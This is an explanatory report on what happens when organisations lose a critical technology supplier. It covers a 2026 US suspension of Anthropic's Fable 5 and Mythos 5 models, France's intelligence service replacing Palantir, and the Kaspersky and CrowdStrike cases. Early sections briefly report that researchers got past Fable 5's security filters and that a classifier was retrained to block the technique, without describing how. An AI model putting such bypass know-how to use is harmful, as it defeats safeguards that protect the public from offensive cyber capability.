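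The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own services, and Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to make it available on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as soon as possible. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved American organisations while Anthropic discussed access for others with the government. Fable 5 users went without the model for more than 18 days, though news reports called this a two-week standoff.

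### What the government feared

Officials feared that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to two cabinet secretaries and the national cyber director, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, said the administration had let Anthropic choose between fixing the problem and withdrawing Fable 5, and that Dario Amodei refused. Anthropic disputes that description and says the weakness was too narrow to justify a withdrawal.

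The government had better grounds for worry than its critics allowed. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 2 June, said that releasing Mythos-level abilities to the public would require safeguards that Anthropic had not built and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had built either. A week later Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale. Anthropic can answer that Fable 5's filters were meant to withhold those abilities, not to release them safely, but the filters are then the only barrier between the public and a model that Anthropic rates above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company also expects that someone will eventually find a way past such filters in general. An official who heard on a Friday that researchers had got past them in one case could not easily have known by that evening that the case was minor.

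Officials may have had a second reason. The news site Semafor reported that the White House was also worried about Chinese access to Mythos. *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, in The Asia Business Daily, cites a Washington Post report that officials lost confidence in Anthropic after a South Korean participant in its security programme came under suspicion of ties to China. A source familiar with the company told the Post that Anthropic immediately revoked that participant's access.

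The order fits the second fear, foreign access, better than the first, a weak filter. Banning foreigners directly addresses foreign access, but a weak filter is just as dangerous when American criminals use the model. This is an inference from the form of the order, because Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. The government may instead have used the legal power that worked fastest.

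Anthropic's later tests supported its view that the bypass was minor. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and reports that it blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the Fable 5 that returned in July was slightly less useful for routine work than the suspended version.

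### Project Glasswing and its members

The organisations with the most to lose belonged to Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gives vetted defenders its strongest security models. In April about 50 partners received an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and began scanning their own software with it. By the start of June they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

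These organisations depended on the models more for some tasks than for others. Anthropic wrote that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws now took longer than finding them. A partner with a long queue of known flaws can therefore lose the tool that finds new ones for two weeks and still have plenty to do. But many partners also used Mythos Preview to write repairs and to check new software before release. A suspension disrupts this work sooner, because the partner must either delay the release or send it out with a weaker check.

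Mythos Preview did not disappear with its successor. The order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic announced that its other models were unaffected. The industrial security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco both told Bloomberg that they still had the preview, as The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* recounts. It was unclear how Anthropic decided which members could keep it. For the foreign bodies that news reports named, the record is thinner:

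| Organisation | Position before the order | Mythos Preview during the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Dragos and Cisco (US) | Early users | Kept |
| Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), Samsung Electronics, SK Telecom | Confirmed as new members, with access from early June | Not established |
| SK Hynix (South Korea) | Named as a new member in the Korean press | Not established |
| NATO | Confirmed that it was joining | Not established |
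| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Invited, with terms still under negotiation | Refused |

CPO Magazine reported that NATO, KISA, Samsung and SK Telecom had each confirmed their membership. The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026) adds that the Korean bodies received access in early June. Any access they had to Mythos 5 ended on 12 June, when Anthropic disabled the model for everyone. But membership does not prove that they used the model. No report shows that NATO had started using it, so it would be a stretch to claim that NATO lost a working defence.

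The Korean case is only a little clearer. South Korea's science ministry had arranged its access through KISA, and The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum* describes disruption to the country's AI-based response to cyber threats as inevitable. The Korean members had joined barely ten days before the suspension, so they probably lost planned uses more than an existing capability. Losing those plans can still disrupt an organisation that has already assigned people to them.

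ENISA did not yet have access to Mythos 5 when the order came. Its spokesperson had confirmed talks but said the conditions were still open, including the extent of Anthropic's own access to EU systems, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. After the order, ENISA learned that it would not get access. It began testing Mythos 5 in September, as the European Commission confirmed to Techzine in *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. By then, the export controls had been gone for two months and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive. The order explains part of the delay, and slow negotiation explains some of the rest.

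For a foreign operator, a second American supplier is only a partial fallback, because the US government can restrict that supplier too. The Chinese company Zhipu AI launched its GLM-5.2 model the day after the shutdown and cited the ban as proof that customers cannot rely on American models. But a security agency that sent its data to Zhipu's cloud would expose the data to Chinese intelligence law. An open-weight model on the agency's own computers avoids both problems, if the agency can accept a model some months behind the best. In South Korea, the suspension strengthened calls for domestic models.

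### Falling back to an older model

The suspension caused little disruption that evening for people who used Fable 5 through Claude's own apps. New sessions opened on the user's default model or on Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released two weeks earlier. Sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error, according to *Suspending Fable 5 access*.

Software that requested Fable 5 by name failed. Willison's script received an error message that included a suggestion to use Opus 4.8. A person can make that change in a minute, but an unattended program that sorts security alerts cannot unless its developer has written code for the case. Switching to Amazon's cloud service did not help, because Amazon also revoked access in all its regions at Anthropic's request, according to a notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

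Anthropic had already built an automatic fallback, but it was designed for refusals rather than suspensions. When Fable 5's classifiers decline a request, Opus 4.8 can answer instead, which Anthropic expected to happen in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refusal reaches the customer's software as a normal response with a label, so the software can recognise it and try another model. A suspended model returns an error without that label, so a program that looks only for refusals will miss the error.

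The built-in retry was also limited. It works only through Anthropic's own interface, not through the Amazon, Google or Microsoft clouds, according to the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in the documentation for its testing tool, Inspect. The only permitted substitute for Fable 5 was Opus 4.8. *Fable 5 launched, then the US government suspended it* (Claude Marketplaces, 2026) reports that developers who used Anthropic's kit for building agents were better placed, because the kit already listed a missing model as a reason to switch to another.

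By coincidence, Anthropic retired two older models, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, on 15 June, three days after the suspension, on a date it had announced in advance. Requests to those models failed in much the same way as requests to Fable 5, so a developer who has prepared properly for a scheduled retirement has also made most of the preparations needed for an emergency ban. This makes it more worrying that Kim found so many developers changing models only after the shutdown date.

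The basic precautions take little work. A developer can keep the model's name in a settings file, treat "model unavailable" as a reason to switch, and regularly run the same test cases on the substitute. The tests matter because prompts may become tailored to the newer model over time. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a post from Fable 5's launch in which Anthropic told developers that older prompts were often too detailed for the model and that they should consider removing some instructions. Developers who did so without keeping the old prompts would have wanted them for the substitute model by Friday night.

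Replacing a model partway through a long task also costs money. A supplier can store the processed text of a conversation so that the model need not read it all again, but Anthropic's *Fallback credit* says that each store works for only one model. A substitute that takes over halfway through an investigation therefore has to process everything from the start. Anthropic offers a credit for this expense after a refusal, but claiming it requires a code that comes with the refusal, so switching from a suspended model presumably would not qualify.

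In security roles, people also need to know when the model changes. If an intrusion detector switches to a weaker model without notice, analysts will trust the absence of alerts as much as before. A security operator should want a record of which model produced each answer, as Inspect provides, and a warning to the people on duty. It should also want a substitute from another supplier. Opus 4.8 was available in June only because Lutnick's order named just two of Anthropic's models.

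On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming tasks, Anthropic reported 80.3 percent for Fable 5 and 69.2 percent for Opus 4.8. By that measure, a user who fell back to the older Opus 4.8 lost about 11 points, while a program with no fallback lost all 80 until somebody repaired it. The gap in security work could be larger or smaller.

Fable 5 had also been available for only three days, which left little time for users to become dependent on it. In the hypothetical defence centre described earlier, the analysts would still have been reading every alert themselves. Most users could return to the model and prompts they had used the week before. Mowshowitz wrote that three days were enough for many people to love Fable 5 and miss it. This is good evidence that the model was better, but not that anyone had become unable to work without it. If the same order had come in December, users would have had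 about six months of accumulated prompts, workflows and staffing decisions, so the easy return to Opus 4.8 in June is a poor guide to how a later withdrawal would have gone.

### The security experts' letter

On 14 June, security specialists sent Lutnick and the national cyber director an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", asking them to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised it. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 signatories two days later.

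Cyber leaders argued that the suspension order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that they also argued that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and Kimi could reproduce the capability that had alarmed the government. These claims seem hard to reconcile, because defenders have not lost much if other models can do the same work.

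Both claims can be true because they concern different capabilities. The first covers everything the two models could do, while the second covers only what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. Anthropic's tests later confirmed the second claim. Stamos made this distinction himself, telling Axios that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security flaws. He said only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could then build complete attacks without human help.

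Stamos's distinction makes the letter's argument coherent, but it also implies that losing Fable 5 did less harm than the letter suggests. The model's filters blocked most explicit security work, including the search for flaws, and passed those requests to Opus 4.8. The signatories themselves wrote that the filters were a joke among security professionals on launch day. Defenders who asked Fable 5 to look for flaws were therefore often already getting answers from Opus 4.8, which stayed online. Defenders mainly lost better help with writing and repairing ordinary software, which still matters for security because much of the work consists of fixing old code.

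The argument that the suspension did harm is much stronger for Mythos 5, because no model on general sale could match it. However, few organisations had Mythos 5, and some of them still had the preview. The signatories wrote their letter two days into the suspension, so they were predicting harm and could not yet point to a missed flaw or a successful attack. Several of them lead companies that sell security products, so they know the work well but also gain from access to better tools.

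Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders must assume their adversaries already have frontier models or earlier ones that are almost as powerful. If those earlier models are good enough for attackers, they ought to be fairly good for defenders too. The best reply is that a small drop in performance may hurt defenders more, because they have to find nearly all the flaws in a system while an attacker needs only one.

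The signatories' weakest claim was that no real risk justified the order. Their comparison with other models answers the concern about Fable 5's safeguards, but not the concern that a Chinese group might obtain Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and which the signatories themselves considered exceptionally capable.

The signatories were more persuasive about procedure. Defense One (2026) reports that they asked for transparent enforcement, with appropriate time to fix a problem before a penalty. Allowing that time is risky if the danger is real, because attackers can use the weakness while the developer repairs it. But the government could make exceptions to the ban. On 26 June it let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again while the general ban continued. It could probably have made a similar exception for at least the best-known defenders on the first day, which would have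 prevented most of the harm the signatories described.

### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit, 2025

A supplier can also decide on its own to withdraw a service. In August 2025 the Guardian reported, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, after a review found evidence that supported parts of the report. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August article, and unnamed intelligence sources told the paper that the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. The reporting did not establish what replaced the AI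 services. The August article had in effect given the unit about seven weeks' notice, and stored recordings are easier to move than prompts and workflows written around one model. Glasswing's members had no such warning in June 2026, and no other supplier could sell them Mythos 5.

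## France's domestic intelligence service and Palantir, 2016 to 2026

The Direction générale de la sécurité intérieure (DGSI), France's domestic intelligence service, has used Palantir software since 2016 and has been looking for a way to stop for most of that time. The service works against terrorism, espionage and foreign interference. It uses Gotham, a platform for combining and searching intelligence from many sources, so replacing it is more like replacing the Pentagon's Maven than replacing Claude. In June 2026 the French government chose ArgonOS, made by the French company ChapsVision, as the successor. But the DGSI's contract with Palantir runs to 2028, and Gotham will stay in use until ArgonOS can take over.

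### How a temporary purchase lasted ten years

In 2015, the year of the November attacks in Paris, it became clear how slowly the French services connected information held in separate systems. The DGSI bought Palantir's Gotham at the end of 2016 because no French product could do the job, according to Journal du Net's *ChapsVision* (2026). Céline Berthon, who now heads the service, told members of parliament on 3 June 2026 that it had regarded the purchase as temporary from the start and had begun looking for a French or European replacement in 2019, when none existed (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées*, 2026). Theatrum Belli's *La DGSI quitte Palantir pour ChapsVision et sa plateforme ArgonOS* (2026) traces the intention to replace Gotham back to 2018, when Laurent Nuñez, now interior minister, ran the service.

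The search led to a state tender called OTDH, the French abbreviation for a tool that processes heterogeneous data, such as phone records, documents and video. ChapsVision dates the call for tenders to 2021, while The Next Web's *France’s intelligence service is dropping Palantir for a homegrown rival* dates it to 2022. The tender was an innovation partnership, a procedure in which a public body pays companies to develop something it cannot yet buy. One lot covered data preparation, and the other covered modelling, security and visualisation, which make up most of what an analyst sees and uses.

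By 2023, three of the nine candidates remained: ChapsVision, Blueway, and Athea, a joint venture of the French companies Atos and Thales. The state later dropped Athea, which press reports say had missed its targets. ChapsVision won the data-preparation lot in late 2024 and the analysis lot in June 2026, according to a company press release reproduced in En-Contact's *Rehab ?* (2026).

These dates largely explain why the DGSI renewed its Palantir contract again in December 2025. ChapsVision had by then been working on data preparation for about a year, but the state had not yet chosen a company to build the part that analysts would use. No French candidate had an operational product. The DGSI therefore signed for three more years, to avoid what Berthon called a break in its ability to process information. The state chose a rival only six months later, but the renewal covers the long period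 between choosing a supplier and having a working system, so the timing seems less awkward than The Next Web finds it.

French industry could build this kind of software. Boursorama's *IA de défense* reports that military intelligence has run Artemis IA, a French platform for mixed data, since 2023. Berthon's account can still be right, because Artemis handles material such as satellite images and intercepted signals, while a domestic service mostly follows people. The hard part was probably fitting a product to the DGSI's work on a programme budget that Theatrum Belli puts at about €40 million. A French product equal to the Gotham of 2016 would not have been enough in 2025, because Gotham had developed since then and the analysts had nine years of files and habits in it.

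### What the platform does

Suppose a hotel register lists a Paul Martin born on 3 May 1990, a phone company has a customer called P. Martin, and a border record spells the surname Marten. The platform first takes in these records and converts them to a common form. ArgonOS can do this with call recordings, satellite images, live video, GPS positions, emails and the contents of phones, according to Journal du Net. It also cleans the data and removes duplicates.

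The platform then has to work out whether the three records describe the same man. This is hard because 10,000 records form almost 50 million pairs, so software that misjudged only one pair in 100,000 would make about 500 mistakes. Some would treat two strangers as one person, and others would treat one suspect as two. Real products use shortcuts to avoid comparing every pair, but they still make both kinds of mistake, and analysts correct the ones they notice.

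The results go into a graph, in which every person, phone, address or vehicle is a point and every known connection is a line. If Martin often phones a garage that rented a van to a suspect, the graph links him to the suspect even if the two have never spoken. Eric Bourry, ChapsVision's vice-president for innovation, told Journal du Net that the graph is meant to connect events that seem unrelated at first. Analysts also edit the graph by hand, confirming or deleting links and noting when an informant is unreliable.

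### Moving the data and moving the analysis

The parts of such a platform differ a great deal in how easily they move to another one:

| Part | Example | What the move requires |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The hotel register | Copying files, which the service often holds elsewhere anyway |
| Merged identities | The decision that three records describe one Paul Martin | Exporting every decision, or letting the new software decide again and make different mistakes |
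| Links and notes | "Brother-in-law, according to an informant" | Matching each type of link in the old system to one in the new |
| Access rules | Only one team may see the informant's name | Rebuilding and testing every rule, since a single error can expose a source |
| Habits | Searches that an analyst has refined over years | Retraining, and a period of slower work |

Raw data is easy to move to a new platform because it existed before the old one, but analysts' work exists only in the form the old platform gave it. The New York Police Department ran into this problem in 2017. BuzzFeed News reported that June that the department was leaving Palantir for Cobalt, a system it had built with IBM. The department had its own arrest records and number-plate readings, but it also wanted the analysis it had produced from them with Palantir's software, in a form Cobalt could read. According to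 the department, Palantir provided a file that was not in a usable standard format and refused to supply a key for translating it. Palantir objected that supplying one would expose its intellectual property.

Palantir's objection had some basis, since the way a product describes links is part of its design. But police officers had made or checked many of those links, and without them Cobalt would start with years of records but none of the conclusions drawn from them. A contract therefore has to specify an export format as well as the customer's ownership of its analysis, and somebody has to load a trial export into another system while the supplier still wants the customer's business. The DGSI has not published its contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether it specifies a format.

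Staff habits and connections to other software can make it hard for an organisation to replace a system even when it can move its data freely. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (Chatelain, 2026), a parliamentary inquiry report, contains evidence of this from French ministries, though it concerns office software and databases rather than intelligence platforms. The foreign ministry wrote that early technical results on leaving Microsoft were good but that its staff might well reject the change. The education ministry could not replace its Oracle databases within three years, partly because migration always competes for staff with work on new functions, which reforms often require urgently.

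The inquiry's best example of a successful exit is the gendarmerie, the military force that polices much of France. It began moving to open-source software in the early 2000s, and fewer than 2 percent of its workstations now have Microsoft Office. Unlike many ministries, it also kept the engineers who manage those workstations on its own staff.

### The announcement and the timetable

On 16 June 2026 the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced in a video that the DGSI had chosen ChapsVision to replace Palantir. Palantir responded that its contract "remains fully in force". Lecornu's office then explained that the service would keep Palantir's tools until it could integrate ChapsVision's, "to avoid a capability gap" (Landauro, *French domestic spy agency ditches Palantir for local rival, PM says*). Palantir and the government were both right, but the video had left out the transition,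 which will probably take several years.

Estimates of the timing vary. Intelligence Online's *Palantir vs. French PM* (2026) estimated that the new system would take months, perhaps years, to become fully operational. On 31 August Journal du Net called ArgonOS mature and wrote that ChapsVision would equip the DGSI's workstations in the coming months. These forecasts may concern different events, because installing ArgonOS on the first workstations could come years before the DGSI switches off Gotham. The government has given no date for either. As of 5 December, there was no report of DGSI analysts using ArgonOS in live investigations.

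ITnews' *Франция пытается заменить Palantir на национальное решение в сфере разведданных*, a second-hand summary of Intelligence Online, adds that the two systems will run in parallel, that migrating the data is slow, and that French agencies disagree over who pays. The first two points fit what Lecornu's office said. A funding dispute would be a more ordinary cause of delay than a software problem, but the claim rests on this one summary.

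### The price of a long transition

Parallel running lets the DGSI replace its main search tool without a gap of even a few weeks. The service has good reason to avoid such a gap. Berthon told the committee in early June that France had already had one jihadist attack and three plots that year. Analysts can also put the same question to both systems and look into the differences before they rely on the new one.

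A faster switch was conceivable. At the same hearing, General Aymeric Bonnemaison, head of the military counter-intelligence service, accepted that a service may have to work with reduced capability for a time to be better protected. He was talking about cyber defence, where a flaw may need fixing at once. Berthon's reasons for the renewal amount to a choice to avoid such a period.

Because of that choice, the DGSI needs two sets of licences, engineers and security checks, and has to keep two graphs consistent. If an analyst establishes in Gotham that P. Martin is a different man, the correction has to be made in ArgonOS too, or the two systems will show different information about a suspect.

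Busy people use the tool they know, and each new investigation they open in Gotham adds to the analysis that must be moved to ArgonOS. If analysts added 5,000 links a month and the migration team transferred 4,000, the backlog would grow by 12,000 links in a year. The DGSI could prevent this by opening every new case in ArgonOS from a fixed date and leaving old cases in Gotham until they close, but it has not said whether it will.

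The transition also prolongs the exposure that the government wants to end. L'Informaticien's *La DGSI remplacera l’américain Palantir par le français ChapsVision* reports that Lecornu said France cannot depend on partners who can turn off the tap. He was alluding to the suspension of Anthropic's newest models four days earlier. The comparison is imperfect if the DGSI runs Gotham on its own machines, as intelligence services usually do with classified data. In that case, as with the Pentagon's copies of Claude, an American order could stop updates, repairs and help from Palantir's engineers, but could not shut the software down in an evening. Chatelain's inquiry treats interrupted updates as a vulnerability in itself.

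Whether waiting is sensible depends on how likely a cut-off is. Suppose that switching now would cost the DGSI 120 point-months of lost capability because ArgonOS is incomplete, and that a year's wait would remove this loss. Suppose also that a sudden loss of Gotham during that year would cost 600 point-months. If p is the chance of that happening, waiting has an expected cost of 600p, so it is the better choice when

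600p < 120, or p < 20%.

The numbers are invented, but they show why a government can call its dependence on Palantir unacceptable and still keep it for years. They also show that the DGSI should first get ArgonOS to the point where analysts can search it, even if it is unfinished. That would give the DGSI a fallback and reduce the 600 long before ArgonOS is as good as Gotham.

The plan's greatest weakness is that if ArgonOS is not ready in 2028, the DGSI will have to negotiate with Palantir again, and Palantir will know that the DGSI has no alternative. France also elects a president in 2027, so the people who decide whether ArgonOS is ready may not be the ones who chose it.

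### What is known about ArgonOS

Nobody has published a comparison of ArgonOS and Gotham. The selection process was long, and ChapsVision says the state chose its platform for performance, security and interoperability. But the tender compared ArgonOS with other candidates for the contract, so beating Blueway does not show that it matches Gotham. Only the DGSI could run the same cases through both products, and it would probably classify the results.

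Palantir's tone changed over the year. When the DGSI renewed the contract in December 2025, the company said it was supporting France's transition to autonomy. In September 2026 its chief executive, Alex Karp, told the news agency AFP that France would hurt itself by relying on French companies that actually run American and Chinese AI, according to Boursorama's *Un 5 à 7 sans préservatif* (2026). Karp did not name ChapsVision or offer evidence about its product.

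His question is fair, since a French platform with an American model inside it could lose that model overnight. But the Pentagon replaced the models in Palantir's own platform within months, while the DGSI has been trying to leave Palantir for most of a decade. If France has to depend on a foreign supplier for either the platform or the model, the model is the safer choice, provided a tested substitute is available.

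*L'américain Palantir vs le français ChapsVision* (Ferjou and Dulin, 2026) suggests that France has only exchanged dependence on an American supplier for dependence on a French one. Dulin works for defence and AI companies, but Chatelain's figures give some support to the idea that a French supplier can be just as hard to leave. French suppliers provide 81 of the applications whose failure could endanger public order or lives. The ministries had identified no substitute for 23 of these and did not answer for another 26.

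The French state has more power over a French supplier. It can use its investment law to block a foreign takeover of ChapsVision, and the US government cannot simply order the company to stop serving the French government. The state also owns the source code of many of the ministries' applications, so it could give the work to someone else. According to Xataka's *A medida que la desconfianza hacia Palantir se extiende por Europa*, ChapsVision's chief executive, Silvano Sansoni, told the Financial Times that the company's code and algorithms are open and transparent. But permission to read code is worth much less than the right to keep and change it, and the terms the DGSI obtained are not public.

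Sansoni also said that, unlike Palantir, ChapsVision does not need to leave its engineers with a customer for years. If so, the DGSI's own staff will learn to run the platform, which would make a later change of supplier easier. They would also have to do more of the migration themselves while looking after two systems.

Olivier Dellenbach founded ChapsVision in 2019, three years after the DGSI bought Gotham, and the company has grown by buying about 25 others. Xataka puts its yearly revenue at about €200 million, against some $4.5 billion for Palantir. En-Contact, a trade magazine for the customer-service industry, doubts that the acquired companies are leaders in their fields. Its examples are mostly marketing and call-centre software, so they are weak evidence about ArgonOS, which uses other acquisitions for search and translation. The greater risk for the DGSI is that a company of its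 size has to finish a demanding product for an intelligence service while several other customers want it too.

One of those customers is Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, which chose ChapsVision's platform in May 2026, according to Intelligence Online's *ChapsVision signe à Berlin* (2026). Other outlets report that it preferred the platform to Palantir's. A second service's approval is some evidence of the platform's quality, though the BfV has not published its reasons or any test results. The reports describe a choice between suppliers, not the removal of a Palantir system already in use. If the BfV has no Gotham files to transfer, it could have ArgonOS fully working well before the DGSI does. The difference in timing would roughly indicate how much of the French delay comes from leaving the old platform.

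## Antivirus and endpoint protection: Kaspersky's removal and CrowdStrike's failure

The DGSI finds Gotham hard to leave because its analysts have put years of work into it. Customers put little work into antivirus software, so it ought to be one of the easier security products to replace. But it has more control over their computers than almost any other program, so a sudden failure can be very damaging. In September 2024, about a million American customers of the Russian company Kaspersky moved to another product, most of them without doing anything. Two months earlier, a faulty update from the American company CrowdStrike had crashed about 8.5 million computers, many of which could not restart.

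### What endpoint protection does

Endpoint protection software runs on the endpoints of a network, which are computers such as laptops, servers and shop tills. It watches what other programs do and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Older antivirus software mostly compared files with signatures, which are patterns taken from known malicious programs. Newer products add classifiers, which are models trained on many harmless and malicious programs, to flag malicious programs that nobody has catalogued.

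CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, combines learned models with written rules. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the AI models are part of the sensor, the program installed on each computer, and arrive with new versions of it. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out small files of detection rules, called Rapid Response Content, so that it can react to new attack techniques without changing the sensor's code. One rule might check for suspicious use of a named pipe, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data.

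Part of such a product usually runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has full access to the machine. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) gives several reasons for this. Kernel software can observe the whole system, can start before malicious programs do, can run faster, and is harder for an attacker with administrator rights to disable. But kernel code cannot fail and restart as an ordinary application can, so an error there may bring down the whole computer.

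### Why protection decays without updates

An antivirus program without updates gets worse at its task, because attackers keep changing what it has to detect. The Pentagon's fixed copy of Claude, by contrast, could still summarise a report as well as before when it fell behind newer models.

Suppose a product catches 98 percent of the attacks that existed at its last update, but only 60 percent of newer ones. If newer attacks make up an additional 5 percent of all attacks each month, they account for 30 percent after six months, and the product then catches

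0.70 × 98 + 0.30 × 60 = 86.6 percent.

It has lost more than 11 points even though nothing on the computer has changed. These figures are invented, and the real rate depends on the product and the attackers. A good classifier slows the decline, since new malicious programs often resemble old ones. But if the classifier no longer changes, an attacker can install a copy and adjust a malicious program until the classifier lets it through.

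Holding a copy of the software therefore protects the customer much less than it protected the Pentagon. The customer depends on a continuing service, and whoever controls the updates can remove most of the software's value without touching the computer.

### The federal directive of 2017

On 13 September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, ordered US federal agencies to find and remove Kaspersky's products. Her department (DHS) was concerned about ties between some Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence. MeriTalk reported at the time that DHS also cited the broad access to files that antivirus software has on any computer.

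DHS's directive *BOD 17-01* gave agencies 30 days to identify Kaspersky products on their systems and 60 days to submit a removal plan. They had to begin carrying out the plan at 90 days and then report every 30 days until they finished, but the directive set no deadline for finishing.

The plan had to state how many computers were affected, what they were used for, which product would replace Kaspersky's, and how much the change would cost. It also had to list the security controls that removal would weaken, such as spam filtering, data encryption and control of mobile devices. An agency might discover that its virus scanner also filtered its email. The plan resembled an exit plan, but agencies wrote it after the decision to leave. Some financial firms must now by law prepare one beforehand.

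This sequence seems better than the one in 2026, when many contractors were still trying to find out where they used Claude after the ban began. But the directive made the search easier by excluding Kaspersky code embedded in other companies' products. It also did not apply to national security systems or certain systems run by the Defense Department and intelligence agencies.

### The Commerce Department's ban of 2024

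The later ban also covered private customers. The Department of Commerce's *Final Determination* (2024), signed on 14 June, came almost three years after the Justice Department asked for a review. It argued that Russian law requires Kaspersky to help the country's security service, and that the company's deep access to computers would let Russia collect data, install malicious software or withhold updates from chosen victims.

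Kaspersky replied that its staff in Russia could see only data that did not identify individuals, and that it had safeguards against malicious code. It also offered to change its American operations and add further technical controls. The department answered that the company's leaders could change its internal policies at will, and that none of the proposed controls would prevent Kaspersky from withholding updates. The department based its decision on what Russia could do with the software and expressly set aside how well the software detected malware. The published determination contains no estimate of the protection customers would lose.

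| | 2017 directive | 2024 determination |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to act | Federal executive agencies | Kaspersky, and companies that resold its software or built it into their own |
| Main dates | Identify by 13 October, plan by 12 November, begin removal on 12 December | No new agreements from 20 July, no updates from 29 September |
| Code inside other companies' products | Excluded | Covered |
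| Replacement | Each agency proposed its own | Customers and suppliers had to arrange it |

During the ten weeks between the two dates in 2024, new customers could no longer come to depend on the product, while existing ones stayed protected as they looked for a replacement. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security said it had allowed updates to continue to give existing customers time to switch.

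The ban did not require people to uninstall the software, so anyone who did nothing would keep a program that still ran but became less useful every week. The department had warned that Russia might leave Americans exposed by withholding updates, but its own order would stop updates for all American customers. Customers knew the date in advance, which made this much less dangerous than a secret cut-off, but attackers knew it too and could have held back a new malicious program until October.

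### How a million customers changed products

Kaspersky and the American company Pango Group prevented most of that exposure by automatically moving the customers to Pango's UltraAV. Pango Group's *Statement on Kaspersky U.S. Customers Transition to UltraAV* (2024) dates the first notices to 5 September. The switch began on 17 September, 12 days before updates had to stop, according to SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky, Pango Respond to User Backlash as Transition to UltraAV Nearly Complete*.

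Kaspersky's software installed UltraAV on nearly a million Windows computers and then deleted itself, according to SC Media's *Kaspersky automatically installs UltraAV, deletes itself on US machines*. Mac and Android users had to set up UltraAV themselves after receiving an email. SecurityWeek's *One Million US Kaspersky Customers Transferred to Pango’s UltraAV* notes that UltraAV lacked Kaspersky's protection for webcams and online payments but added identity theft insurance.

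Pango promised "comparable protections" but gave no detection results in its statement. The transfer avoided a long period without antivirus software. It matters more to customers whether UltraAV caught as much malware as Kaspersky did, which cannot be determined from a list of features.

Some customers were alarmed to find a program they had not installed. HotHardware's *Kaspersky Antivirus Begins Forcing UltraAV On PCs As It Removes Itself* describes one who removed UltraAV, restarted the computer and found it still there. Such complaints are not evidence of how common the problem was. Installing UltraAV without permission gave customers a security product they had not chosen, but waiting for each customer's permission would have left those who were slow to respond unprotected.

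The transfer also demonstrated the power that worried the Commerce Department. Kaspersky installed another company's program on hundreds of thousands of American computers without users clicking on anything. It did this to protect its customers, but it could have installed something harmful in the same way. This deep access also made Kaspersky's product unusually easy to replace, as long as the company cooperated.

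### Why replacement was easy, and where it was not

Many companies sell antivirus products that provide roughly the same protection, and Windows gives them a common way to take over that role. According to Sophos, a British security company, a supplier registers its product with Windows through a standard early-starting driver, a small program in the kernel, and can then turn off Microsoft's Defender. Defender is enabled by default, so the owner of an ordinary PC already has a fallback. Nothing similar existed for Gotham in 2016 or for Mythos 5 in June 2026.

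Home users also have little to transfer when they switch products. They have no prompts to rewrite or graph of suspects to export, and the new software comes with its supplier's knowledge of malicious programs. A large organisation, however, may have spent years recording which unusual but harmless programs the scanner should ignore, and a new product will raise false alarms about them until somebody re-enters the exceptions. If staff respond by switching off whole categories of warning, the organisation may lose protection that either product could have provided.

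Copies of Kaspersky's software embedded in other products are the hardest to remove. A company can license a scanning engine, build it into a mail server or network device and sell the result under its own brand, a practice called white-labelling. The customer may not know that the product contains Kaspersky's engine. The Commerce Department argued that this increased the risk, because the software could enter sensitive networks without anyone realising. White-labelling also weakens the market's main advantage, its ready supply of substitutes, because only the device's maker may be able to replace the engine inside it. If the maker has gone out of business, the device may go on scanning with an engine that no longer receives updates, and its owner may have no reason to suspect a problem.

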